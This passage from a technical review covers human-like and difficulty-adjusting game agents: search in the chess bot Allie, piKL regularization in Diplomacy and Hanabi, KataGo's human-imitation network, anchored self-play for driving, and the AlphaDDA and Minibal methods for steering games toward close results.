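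Some of these errors come from drawing moves at random. A move with a probability of 2 percent turns up in one such position out of 50, and an expert will punish it. According to *Matilda*, the versions with search play the search's top move, so they may have gained strength just by no longer drawing at random. The greedy version gives a rough estimate of this gain. It uses the same rating token against 2500-rated players as the version without search, but always plays the most probable move, and it performed 124 points better. Fixed search added another 58 points, and adaptive search added 210 more. Even if the first 124 points came from removing the random draw, looking ahead accounts for about two thirds of the 392-point improvement from 2136 to 2528.

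The difference between fixed and adaptive search is the most surprising result, because both use 50 simulations on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concentrating the search on critical positions helps. A blitz game contains many recaptures and familiar opening moves that don't need 50 simulations, and a few positions that need more. But the budgets are equal only when averaged over all positions. If Allie predicts longer thinking times in games between experts, it also searched more in those games, which could account for some of the difference.

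Move-matching accuracy barely registers any of this. It is 55.7 percent without search and 55.9 percent with either kind of search, although the two kinds differ by 210 rating points against experts. There are several reasons:

- Accuracy counts every position equally, while a game between strong players often depends on one or two moves.
- The test covers players of all ratings, and adaptive search improved accuracy only from about 2300 upward.
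- The test looks at the policy's most probable move, even for the version that draws at random when it plays. The improbable blunders that cost that version games never enter the calculation.

A better network may reduce the need for search. Monroe and colleagues write that earlier work often used search to compensate for weak models of human play. Their Maia-3 predicts human moves without search more accurately than Allie does with it. Among very strong players, its lead over earlier models without search reaches 5 percentage points. But Allie's results show that two systems can have the same accuracy and very different strength, so only games against experts could establish whether Maia-3 matches their strength. *Matilda* uses an engine's search to re-rank the moves that a human model proposes. By contrast, Allie's search relies on human estimates throughout, so it looks for positions that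 people tend to win.

### What the players noticed

After each game, Zhang and colleagues invited the player to take a survey. Among respondents, 28.9 percent strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8 percent for Maia, and 38.6 percent strongly agreed that they had enjoyed the game, compared with 27.5 percent for Maia. This adds a little to the limited evidence on whether people enjoy playing Maia. Allie's advantage was much larger for enjoyment than for human likeness, so something besides humanlike play may have made it more fun. The answers come only from people who chose both to play a bot and to fill out the survey.

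A player rated 1139 repeated an old complaint about weakened engines, writing that Stockfish at a suitable level makes bizarre moves. The player added that a novice might miss a fork but would never give up a queen for nothing, and that Allie didn't either. Another, rated 1637, said that the bot moved fast and took its time at the right moments. A third, rated 1640, said that it resigned exactly when a human would and seemed to lose heart as its position got worse.

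Others disagreed about resignation. A player rated 1940 had never gotten Allie to resign, and the player who won the dropped piece had also expected it to resign. The test's 86.4 percent figure comes from positions in games between humans, and Allie's own lost positions may differ.

Players also complained about long pauses over moves that needed no thought. One, rated 1998, noticed that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook at the end of a combination, when a person who had planned the combination would have captured at once. This may be because Allie predicts a single average time. If some people capture instantly and others check first, the average is a few seconds, which is too long for someone who has already worked out the sequence. Another player, rated 2004, was surprised that Allie readily traded pieces when a piece down, since people in that situation usually keep pieces on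 the board and hope for a mistake.

Besides the pauses, players most often complained that Allie blundered late in the game. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with their finding that Allie predicts human moves better as the game goes on, and suggest that players may have judged Allie differently because they knew it was a bot. But both observations can be true, because late positions often have few reasonable moves, which raises prediction accuracy, while a single mistake can still lose the game. The accuracy test also excludes positions in which a player has less than 30 seconds left, which in blitz come mostly at the end of the game.

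Allie's blunders may also be partly because it can't see the clock. Many late moves in the training games came from people who were nearly out of time, so Allie's policy for such positions mixes careful moves with rushed ones, and it may play a rushed move with plenty of time left. Kumar S's finding that remaining time makes human moves easier to predict supports this explanation, but nobody has tested it on Allie.

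Every opponent knew that Allie was a bot. A May 2024 blog entry listed in Lichess' *Chess bot posts* publicly invited people to play "yet another human-like chess bot." Besides affecting the survey, that knowledge could have inflated the bot's performance rating, since people may experiment or try less hard against a program. The 2004-rated player who objected to the trades also said they would probably have suspected nothing in an ordinary game. Zhang and colleagues propose a test in which players do not know whether they face a person or a program.

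The results also apply only to blitz. There is less data on slow games because people play most online games at fast time controls. In slow games, a person may think for several minutes and calculate much further ahead, so a search of about 50 simulations might not be enough to match them. Nobody knows whether thinking time would be as good a guide to where search is needed in these games. ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, the project's code page, announces a second version that supports all time controls and performs significantly better, but gives no test results for it.

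## Diplomacy agents penalized for straying from human play

Imitation learning makes agents play like humans, but in games that reward planning, they end up weaker than the strong players they copy. Agents trained through self-play become strong without learning to play like humans. This may make them unpleasant to face in chess, but they still win. In a game that requires cooperation, it can also make them lose, because the other players can't predict what they will do.

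*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example from language. If copies of an agent learned to cooperate by sending each other free-form messages, they would develop their own code, which would almost certainly not be English. Conventions about moves can be just as arbitrary. DORA, an earlier self-play agent for the board game Diplomacy, was superhuman in a two-player version but did poorly in the full seven-player game unless the other players were copies of itself.

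Jacob and colleagues, whose search slightly improved Maia's accuracy, addressed both weaknesses with a method called piKL. Its single objective rewards good results and penalizes departures from human play.

### A price for departing from human play

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero when they are identical. For an agent's policy π and a policy τ that predicts human play, it is

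D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

where the sum runs over the available actions a and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose people capture in 70 percent of positions of a certain kind and retreat in 30 percent. An agent that does the same has a divergence of zero. An agent that always captures has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36. For an agent that always retreats it is log(1/0.3), or 1.20, because retreating is the less common human choice.

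piKL maximizes

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, a fixed imitation-learned policy that the agent pays a penalty for departing from, and λ is the price per unit of divergence. If each action has a known value Q(a), one can work out the best policy in three steps:

1. Adding a little probability to action a raises the expected reward at the rate Q(a). It raises the penalty at the rate λ × (log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1).
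2. At the best policy, the difference between these two rates is the same for every action. Otherwise the agent could improve by shifting probability from an action with a lower difference to one with a higher difference.
3. Q(a) − λ × log(π(a)/τ(a)) is therefore a constant. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The agent multiplies the probability that a human would choose each action by the exponential of the action's value divided by λ, then rescales the results to sum to one.

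If retreating is better than capturing by 0.2, an agent with λ = 10 retreats 30 percent of the time, just as people do. That rises to 34 percent with λ = 1, 76 percent with λ = 0.1, and almost 100 percent with λ = 0.01. The agent follows the anchor policy when λ is very large and picks the action with the highest value when λ is very small. Differences in value much smaller than λ hardly affect its choice. It never plays an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, however good that action is.

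### Why tree search already does something similar

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a human policy solves almost the same problem, as Allie's search showed in practice. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out why. Under the rule that Allie's search uses, each simulation follows the move with the highest Q + b × P × √N / (1 + n). The second part, which is proportional to the move's human probability P, falls every time the search tries the move. Because the search always tries the move with the highest sum, the sums even out at some common level α. Setting the expression equal to α and solving for the move's share of the simulations gives approximately

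share = λ × P / (α − Q), with λ ≈ b / √N

Grill and colleagues proved that this is the policy that maximizes expected value minus λ times a KL divergence. The penalty weakens as the search gets longer, and with 100 times as many simulations, λ is a tenth as large. This is why Allie's designers raised b for longer searches.

The divergence in tree search runs in the other direction, D(τ ‖ π). It weights each action by how often people choose it, so the penalty becomes infinite if the agent never plays a move that people play. piKL's version weights each action by how often the agent chooses it, and mainly penalizes moves that people rarely make. The difference matters most for popular blunders. Suppose 70 percent of people choose a move that is worse than the alternative by 1, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and λ is 0.1. An agent using the piKL formula plays that move about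 0.01 percent of the time, while one using the tree-search formula still plays it about 7 percent of the time. That would matter a lot for an opponent meant to share human mistakes, but Jacob and colleagues wanted strong agents, and found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having a reasonable one.

### Search that improves both strength and accuracy

Jacob and colleagues point out that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used a standard engine's settings for the tree search that made Maia less accurate. Jacob's team tried 50 simulations per move with several values of b, which they write as c. They also trained a network on about 73,000 professional Go games and tested it the same way.

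| Network | Players predicted | Accuracy without search | Best accuracy with search | Accuracy with the weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Rated 1100–1199 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | Rated 1500–1599 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | Rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go network | Professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search improved every network's predictions when the penalty was strong enough and made them all worse when it was weakest. Maia 1900 predicted best with a weaker penalty than the lower-rated models did, which suggests that stronger players respond to smaller differences in value. Search also helped more when a model predicted players rated above those it was trained on, so adding search to a network's policy resembles moving from weaker to stronger human play.

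Jacob and colleagues then ran 1,000 games at each setting between a network with search and the same network without it. At most settings, search improved both the network's results and its accuracy in predicting human moves. At some, the network with search won more than 90 percent of games while still predicting human moves better. By the Elo formula, a 90 percent score corresponds to an advantage of about 380 points. Both sides chose their moves by random sampling, so part of that advantage, like part of Allie's gain from search, probably came from fewer improbable blunders. None of these games were against people, so they don't show that Maia 1900 with search plays at a 1900 level.

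### Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once

Diplomacy divides a map of Europe into 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centers. Seven players start with three or four centers each, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighboring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Attacks usually need support, so players can rarely win without cooperating, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

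If nobody wins, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centers and divides it by the sum of everyone's squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centers would score 66, 23 and 11 percent. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

Tree search does not work here, because the value of an order depends on what the other six players order at the same moment. A player who always chose the same order in a given situation would also be predictable. Jacob and colleagues therefore adapted Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts every player's policy in response to the others. On each turn, their agent does the following:

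1. It takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a policy trained on human games.
2. It simulates many rounds of choices. In each round, every player draws an action, and a value network trained on human games estimates the results.
3. After each round, it updates each player's probabilities to be proportional to exp((Q + λ × log τ) / (κ + λ)). Q is now the action's average result against the others' choices so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as the rounds continue. As κ approaches zero, the formula becomes τ × exp(Q/λ).
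4. It averages its own policy over the rounds and draws its real orders from that average.

Jacob and colleagues proved two guarantees for this procedure. With enough rounds, the policy's divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the policies also come close to a Nash equilibrium, in that neither player could gain more than an amount proportional to λ by changing policy alone. The second guarantee does not extend to seven-player Diplomacy, so the evidence there has to come from games.

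The researchers tested how well the agents predicted human orders in 226 games, and had each agent play 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored about 20 percent, 1.4 times the 14.3 percent that an imitation agent averages against copies of itself. With λ = 0.001, piKL was less accurate than imitation but more accurate than search without a penalty. It also scored higher than that search, so a mild preference for human play made the agent stronger. DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of human orders.

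Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

### Diplodocus: a human model of the others

piKL uses the same λ for everyone, so an agent that expects humanlike play from others must also play that way itself. Bakhtin and colleagues separated the two. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as though each player had drawn a λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The high values represent players who stick closely to human habits, and the low values represent players who pursue the best result. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. The others don't know which type of player it is, so it continues to assume that they expect the full range.

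On the first turn, the agent sets λ, the weight of the penalty on its own moves, to 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and closer to human ones. After that, the penalty is nearly zero, but human play still influences the agent's moves through its training and its predictions of the other players.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained Diplodocus by anchored self-play, which penalizes departures from a fixed human policy. The agent used the penalized search on every turn and trained its policy and value networks on the results. As training continued, DORA and a similar agent that had started from human data both drifted away from human play, while Diplodocus improved its score and still predicted human moves well. Starting from human games was therefore not enough to prevent drift, and the penalty had to remain in place during training.

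For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues also built BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against a plain imitation of people. They argue that it learns to exploit mistakes that the imitation makes more often than people do. In Diplodocus's model, other players are less likely to make very bad moves, so its value estimates are more reliable in positions that require accurate play.

Diplodocus then played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven players was an agent but not which one. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, played 50 games each, as did BRBot and DORA.

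| Participant | Rank by Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error. Both versions of Diplodocus did much better than an equal share of 14.3 percent. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. The contractor running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early. Games between agents provide stronger evidence for the method. In a mixed pool, the two versions scored 29 and 28 percent, compared with 18 percent for BRBot.

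Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, and each chose one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

All of these agents still try to do well. Resembling people partly helps them do that, because it lets them predict other players and act in ways those players can interpret. Nothing in the objective rewards an even match, and Diplodocus scored almost twice an equal share. It may be a good ally for an expert, but a beginner would not find it any easier to beat.

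### KataGo's human-imitation network

In Go, the same formula can be used to produce human-style play. KataGo is an open-source Go engine that learned to play at a superhuman level through self-play. In July 2024 its developers released an additional network trained to predict human moves. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes it as covering players of all ranks and many time periods. A user can select an amateur rank or a historical year, going back to 1800 according to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*. Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

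In one position in the release notes, KataGo predicts that a 20-kyu player will follow the opponent's last move. For a 1-dan player it predicts moves that make good local shape, and for a 9-dan player it predicts an attack on a specific weak point, which is one of the best moves on the board.

For the closest imitation of a rank, the documentation page *Analysis Engine* recommends drawing a move at random from the network's policy, with no search. Even a few simulations usually make the engine too strong for the rank, because they solve tactical problems that weaker players would miss. At high dan levels the network without search begins to fall short, just as Allie's did against chess experts. The documentation suggests choosing moves there with probability proportional to

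human probability × exp(utility / 0.5)

This is the piKL formula with λ = 0.5, and KataGo's setting for it has "PiklLambda" in its name. The human network supplies the probabilities and the main engine supplies the utility, which falls by 0.5 when a move lowers the winning chance by about 25 percentage points. Such a move keeps e^(−1), or 37 percent, of its weight relative to a move that doesn't lower the winning chance. KataGo therefore still makes small human inaccuracies but rarely makes large blunders. A later release, KataGo v1.15.3, includes an example configuration that may be slightly superhuman while keeping some human style.

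*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that the network has learned real differences between ranks. The researchers used its predictions at ten ranks, together with other measures, to place players in one of 11 groups from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan. Given ten games by players of the same rank, their method chose the right group 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent without the network's predictions.

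That test did not include beginners, and the network may be too weak at their level. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, one player who estimated their rank at 18 to 20 kyu reported regularly beating the 10-kyu setting, but wondered whether the configuration was wrong. Another participant suggested that the training data contained too few games by weak players.

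### Partners in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. If they make three mistakes, they score zero. A hint often conveys more than its literal meaning, so partners depend on shared conventions.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, trained a Hanabi partner in three steps, starting from about 240,000 games between people:

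1. They trained an imitation policy and ran piKL search on top of it with different values of λ. They then trained a new model on the resulting games, to represent players of different strengths.
2. They trained an agent to play well with that model, with a small penalty for departing from the original imitation policy.
3. During real games, the agent ran a search that stayed close to its trained policy and served mainly to prevent serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

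Their baseline was an agent trained without a penalty to play well with the plain imitation policy. In the first experiment, 56 people of varied skill each played with the new agent, the baseline and a human expert they did not know. They averaged 17.2 points with the new agent, 16.7 with the baseline and 14.5 with the expert. Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent was a better partner for strangers than the experts were, but the standard errors are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so its lead over the experts is uncertain. The 14 participants who were experts themselves did better with a human expert, averaging 23.1 points compared with 19.3 with the agent.

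In the second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points with the new agent and 21.2 with the baseline, and achieved perfect scores in 32 and 23 percent of games, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The new agent combined all three steps, so the experiments also don't show how much the penalty contributed.

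### Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving

The Hanabi method needed a large collection of human games. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested how little human data an anchor requires in simulated traffic. They trained anchor policies on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving. Each driving agent then learned from 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. Its reward was 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, minus a penalty for diverging from the anchor.

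The penalty is D(τ ‖ π), the same direction as in tree search. Because the anchor is fixed, minimizing this penalty is equivalent to minimizing the average −log p of the anchor's actions, where p is the probability the agent assigns to them. Maia is trained with the same kind of penalty, but here it applies in situations the agent reaches through its own driving, many of which aren't in the human recordings.

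Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. Agents trained with plain self-play caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenarios. Adding an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 0.7 percent, and an anchor trained on three hours reduced it to 0.6 percent. An imitation-based system trained on 52 days of driving moved more like the recorded humans than the anchored agent did, but it caused collisions more often, in 1.6 percent of scenarios.

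The anchored agents also drove less aggressively. They kept a greater distance, yielded at intersections and took an average of 64 time steps to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for plain self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues relate this to satisficing, which means seeking an outcome that meets a set standard rather than the best one. A human driver wants to arrive on time, while an agent that values early rewards more than later ones learns to hurry. But the anchored agents have no such standard. They still maximize reward, and they slow down because training penalizes them for departing from the anchor.

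The benefit was narrower than it appears from the collision rates. With 30 minutes of data, the agent left the road in 1.4 percent of scenarios, up from 0.6 percent. It completed 96.8 percent of scenarios without a collision or leaving the road, almost the same as the 96.7 percent for plain self-play. The recorded cars could not react to the agent and sometimes drove into it from behind. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the agent with simple rule-based drivers that do react, but not with people, so it is unknown whether human drivers would find the anchored agent easier to share a road with.

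## AlphaDDA and Minibal: steering a game toward a close result

Allie gives most players an even match by imitating a human with the same rating, which it learned to do from millions of human games. An agent can also aim for a close result directly, by estimating who is ahead and playing less strongly when it is winning. It can learn everything it needs from self-play, but nothing in this approach makes its moves resemble a person's.

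Steering a game toward a close result is a form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, which means changing a game's difficulty during or between rounds in response to the player's performance. Many video games keep a number, such as a character's remaining health, that the program can use to judge how a player is doing. Fujita (2021) points out in *AlphaDDA* that a board game provides only the position, so the agent has to work out from the board who is ahead.

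### Three ways to weaken AlphaZero

An AlphaZero-type network already makes that estimate, because one of its two outputs is a value. Fujita trained such networks for Othello, 6×6 Othello, and Connect4, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. AlphaDDA uses the trained network unchanged. Before each move, it averages the last few values to get v̄, which ranges from −1 (AlphaDDA is sure to lose) to 1 (it is sure to win). The higher v̄ is, the weaker AlphaDDA plays. Fujita compared three ways of weakening its play.

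The simulation version shortens the tree search:

number of simulations = 10^(−A × (v̄ + B)), rounded up, but at most N_max

In Connect4, A is 2, B is −1.4 and N_max is 200. The agent runs the full 200 simulations when v̄ is about 0.25 or lower, 64 when it is 0.5, 20 when it is 0.75, and 7 when it is 1.

The dropout version weakens the network by turning off a random share of the units near its outputs. The share rises in proportion to v̄ above a threshold, up to 95 percent. In Connect4 this works almost like an on/off switch, because dropout begins at a v̄ of 0.2 and reaches its maximum just below 0.3.

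The changed-score version alters the score that guides the search so that it favors moves leading to a position with the value −v̄, the negative of the recent average. If the agent has been ahead by 0.8 on average, the search favors positions in which it is behind by 0.8.

### How well AlphaDDA matched its opponents

Each version played 100 games against each of eight programs, moving first in half the games. The opponents included AlphaZero at full strength, a program that makes random moves, minimax programs that search three moves ahead, and tree searches that play out random games instead of using a network. The table shows AlphaDDA's wins, losses and draws in Connect4 against the five opponents that Fujita rated.

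| Opponent | Rating | Simulation version | Dropout version | Changed-score version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1978 | 2–2–96 | 1–19–80 | 0–72–28 |
| Tree search, 300 simulations | 1731 | 22–76–2 | 29–67–4 | 0–100–0 |
| Tree search, 100 simulations | 1506 | 46–54–0 | 55–42–3 | 1–98–1 |
| Minimax | 1355 | 69–30–1 | 73–27–0 | 0–99–1 |
| Random moves | 931 | 98–2–0 | 100–0–0 | 46–49–5 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaZero should score about 97 percent against the minimax program, and the simulation version of AlphaDDA scored 70. Against the tree search with 300 simulations, it weakened its play too much. AlphaZero should score about 81 percent, but AlphaDDA scored 23, which corresponds to a deficit of 210 rating points. Fujita counts both results as successful adjustments, which is generous given that Allie's largest error with adaptive search was 95 points.

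A fairly even average can also hide an imbalance. In Othello, the simulation version won 59 percent of its games against one of the minimax programs, but it won 90 percent when it moved first and 28 percent when it moved second.

Neither the simulation version nor the dropout version could lose to an opponent playing random moves, because the trained network plays better than chance even with a single simulation or with 95 percent of its units switched off. Fujita suggests switching to a weaker algorithm against opponents that weak.

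The changed-score version had the reverse problem, and random play was the only level it matched in all three games. One Othello game shows why. The agent's average value was 0.83 when it made a move that let its opponent take a corner, and two turns later the average was −0.61. It then played well enough to raise the average to 0.49. The values balanced out over time, as intended, but the result depends on who is ahead at the end. Fujita explains that late in a game the agent often cannot repair the damage it has done to its own position.

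The simulation version could blunder just as badly. In one Connect4 game, its opponent had three discs in place and needed one more to win. AlphaDDA's average value was at its maximum, so it ran only 7 simulations, failed to block and lost. A search two moves deep would have found the block. The high value was also misleading, because the network's values estimate the result when a full search follows and deals with such threats. Players complain about the same kind of mistake in weakened versions of Stockfish.

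Finding the constants took a lot of computing. For each game, Fujita tried several values for each constant, in every combination, and ran 40 matches per combination against each of five opponents. For the simulation version, that comes to 580 combinations and 116,000 matches. The best constants differed from game to game, so the search would have to be repeated for a new one.

In *Minibal*, Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026) criticize AlphaDDA for this. They also write that it needs many games against the intended opponent or others of similar skill. This second criticism is only partly fair, because three of the eight opponents were not used for tuning. In Connect4, the simulation version won between 32 and 68 percent of its games against those three, about as balanced as its results against the others. In 6×6 Othello, however, it won 96 percent of its games against one of the three.

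### Changing which searched move the agent plays

Short searches tend to miss tactics. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs*, give the example of the ladder in Go, a simple capturing sequence that people learn early but programs often need search to handle. Below a certain number of simulations, a program's strength collapses. Wu and colleagues therefore leave the search at full length and change which searched move the agent plays.

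Their method builds on a rule that Sephton and colleagues proposed in 2015. If the search has spent N(i) simulations on move i, the agent plays that move with probability

N(i)^z / (sum of N(j)^z over all candidate moves j)

The strength index z can be any number. When z is very large, the agent always plays the most-searched move, as AlphaZero does. When z is zero, the agent chooses among the candidates at random, and when z is negative, it favors the least-searched moves.

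Wu and colleagues added a threshold that removes every move that received less than a tenth as many simulations as the most-searched move. Suppose three moves received 100, 50 and 5 simulations. The third falls below the threshold of 10, so the agent never plays it. With z = 2, the agent plays the first move 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. With z = 0 the split is even, and with z = −2 it is 20 to 80.

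The threshold addresses the main fault of Stockfish's skill levels, which always keep at least four candidate moves, even if three of them are terrible. When only one move is good, a tree search spends nearly all its simulations on that move. The others fall below the threshold, so the agent plays the good move at any setting of z.

In ELF OpenGo, an AlphaZero-style Go program, raising the index from z = −2 to z = 2 increased the rating by about 830 points, almost in a straight line. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) tested the method on a single-player number puzzle. With 140 simulations per move and a threshold of a quarter, the average score ranged from about 325,000 points at z = 0 to 472,000 at z = 5. With 4,400 simulations, it stayed between 538,000 and 554,000, so the index had little effect. A longer search may concentrate so heavily on the best moves that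 few alternatives pass the threshold.

Wu and colleagues tried two ways for the agent to find the z that matches an unknown opponent. One lowers z after each win and raises it after each loss, in steps that shrink over time. The other changes z during the game, lowering it when the search estimates the agent's chance of winning at above 50 percent and raising it when the estimate is below. They tested both against copies of the same program with fixed values of z.

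| Opponent's z | Wins with z fixed at 0 | Wins when adjusting between games | Wins when adjusting within a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (strongest) | 6% | 43% | 29% |
| 1 | 9% | 47% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 52% | 43% |
| −1 | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| −2 (weakest) | 88% | 55% | 71% |

Adjusting between games came close to an even match but averaged over 100 games per opponent, more than most people would play. Adjusting within a game helped less. Wu and colleagues explain that early moves strongly affect the result in Go, and the agent makes them before it has seen enough of its opponent. They also had to shrink the adjustments to zero over the first 150 moves or so, because otherwise the agent made unreasonable concessions whenever it was ahead, much as AlphaDDA does.

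### Estimating a player's level from a few games

An agent that knew its opponent's level in advance could play at that level from the first move. A rating gives the level, but new players don't have one, and a rating takes many games to settle because it uses only the results. *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games* (Chen, Shih and Wu, 2025) estimates a player's level from their moves instead.

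The network takes a position and a move and returns a strength score. At each training step, it scores seven moves from players of each rank and is adjusted so that the average scores follow the order of the ranks. To place an unknown player, the method averages the scores of that player's moves and picks the rank with the nearest average. With 15 games of Go, it picked the right one of 11 ranks more than 80 percent of the time, while an ordinary classifier reached 49 percent with 100 games. In chess, with eight bands of 200 rating points, the method needed 26 games to pass 80 percent.

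Chen and colleagues also built the strength score into a tree search. The search follows the same rule as Allie's, but reduces P, a move's probability under the policy, in proportion to the gap between the move's strength score and the target rank's score. It therefore spends less time on moves that are too strong or too weak for that rank. Against a copy set to 5 dan, the agent won 74 percent of its games when set to 9 dan and 4 percent when set to 3–5 kyu.

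This agent chose the same move as human Go players in 51.3 percent of positions, compared with 42.6 percent for the strength index of Wu and colleagues. The same search without any adjustment matched 50.4 percent, so most of the difference comes from the index choosing moves at random.

The adjustment worked only because the training included an extra rank, below all the others, made up of random moves. A network trained without that rank was trained only on moves that people play, so it gave unreliable scores to the odd moves that a search explores. The agent using that network matched slightly more human moves in Go (52.9 percent) but won at most 6 percent of its games against the 5-dan copy, whatever rank it was set to.

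Kuboki and colleagues combined this strength score with policies from KataGo's human-imitation network for Go and the Maia models for chess. For each skill level, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the player's moves in a game under that level's policy. With 20 games, they identified the right group 92 percent of the time in Go and 86 percent in chess, compared with 84 and 80 percent using the strength score alone.

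Policies for weaker players helped tell strong players apart. The 5-dan and 7-dan policies assign almost the same probability to 9-dan players' moves as to 8-dan players' moves. The 1-dan policy assigns clearly less to the 9-dan players' moves, because 9-dan players more often play moves that a 1-dan player would not consider.

These accuracies are too optimistic for an agent facing one person. The test games came from many players of the same rank, so their different habits and weaknesses averaged out. When Kuboki and colleagues used 15 games by a single player, accuracy was 63 percent in Go and 60 percent in chess, compared with 89 and 78 percent for mixed games from the same test set. A single player's rating may also be close to the edge of a band. A mixed sample from the 1600–1799 band averages around 1700, but underestimating a player rated 1610 by 11 points is enough to pick the wrong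 band.

The estimate was within one group of the correct one about 97 percent of the time in both games. In chess, that can still mean an error of 200 rating points, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score 76 percent.

### Minibal: searching for a narrow win

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave wanted an agent that needs neither an estimate of the opponent's level nor constants tuned for each game. Minibal searches without a handicap but aims for a close result instead of the best one. Like Stockfish, it assumes that the opponent will play the best reply. On its own turns, including future turns in the search, it applies a balancing rule.

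The rule needs a measure of how close a result is, so each finished game has a score between −1 and 1. In chess, Chinese chess and draughts, the score depends on the pieces left on the board. In the other games tested, it depends on how long the game lasted. A network, trained through self-play to win, estimates the score of unfinished games.

Minibal has two versions. The near version picks the move whose value is closest to zero. The positive version picks the smallest value that is not negative, and if every move has a negative value, it picks the one closest to zero. Suppose an agent can choose among three moves:

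| Move | Value | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.60 | An ordinary agent, because it is the highest |
| B | +0.08 | The positive version, because it is the narrowest win |
| C | −0.03 | The near version, because it is closest to zero |

If A and B were replaced by a single move with a value of −0.40, all three agents would play C. The two versions of Minibal therefore differ only when a slightly losing move is closer to zero than any move that wins or draws. The positive version is not strictly satisficing, because it looks for the smallest win rather than any acceptable one.

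Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested both versions in chess, Chinese chess, international draughts, Lines of Action, Connect6, Havannah and a variant of Gomoku. They trained 40 networks for each game. Minibal used the 20 strongest, and an opponent that tried to win used the 20 weakest, reset to an earlier stage of training to make them weaker still. Each strong network faced each weak one twice, once moving first and once second, for a total of 800 matches per game. The table shows averages over the seven games when Minibal had 20 seconds per move and its opponent had one second. Gain counts a win as 100, a draw as 0 and a loss as −100.

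| Agent | Average gain | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 92.7 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.59 |
| Minibal, positive version | −3.0 | 21% | 54% | 24% | −0.02 |
| Minibal, near version | −69.0 | 1% | 30% | 69% | −0.21 |

The positive version made a very one-sided contest nearly even. A gain of −3.0 corresponds to a score of 48.5 percent, or a deficit of about 10 rating points.

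The near version lost most of its games, usually by a small margin. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave hypothesize that it too often chooses slightly losing positions, which gives even a weak opponent many chances to turn a small advantage into a win. They have not tested this, but it fits the rule. The opponent always tries to win, while the near version gives up any advantage it gains, so mistakes on either side tend to favor the opponent. AlphaDDA's changed-score version also aimed at a value instead of a win, and lost to nearly everyone. The positive version stays on the winning side of zero when it can, so when it makes a small mistake, it is more likely to give up a win than a draw.

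### How balanced is Minibal?

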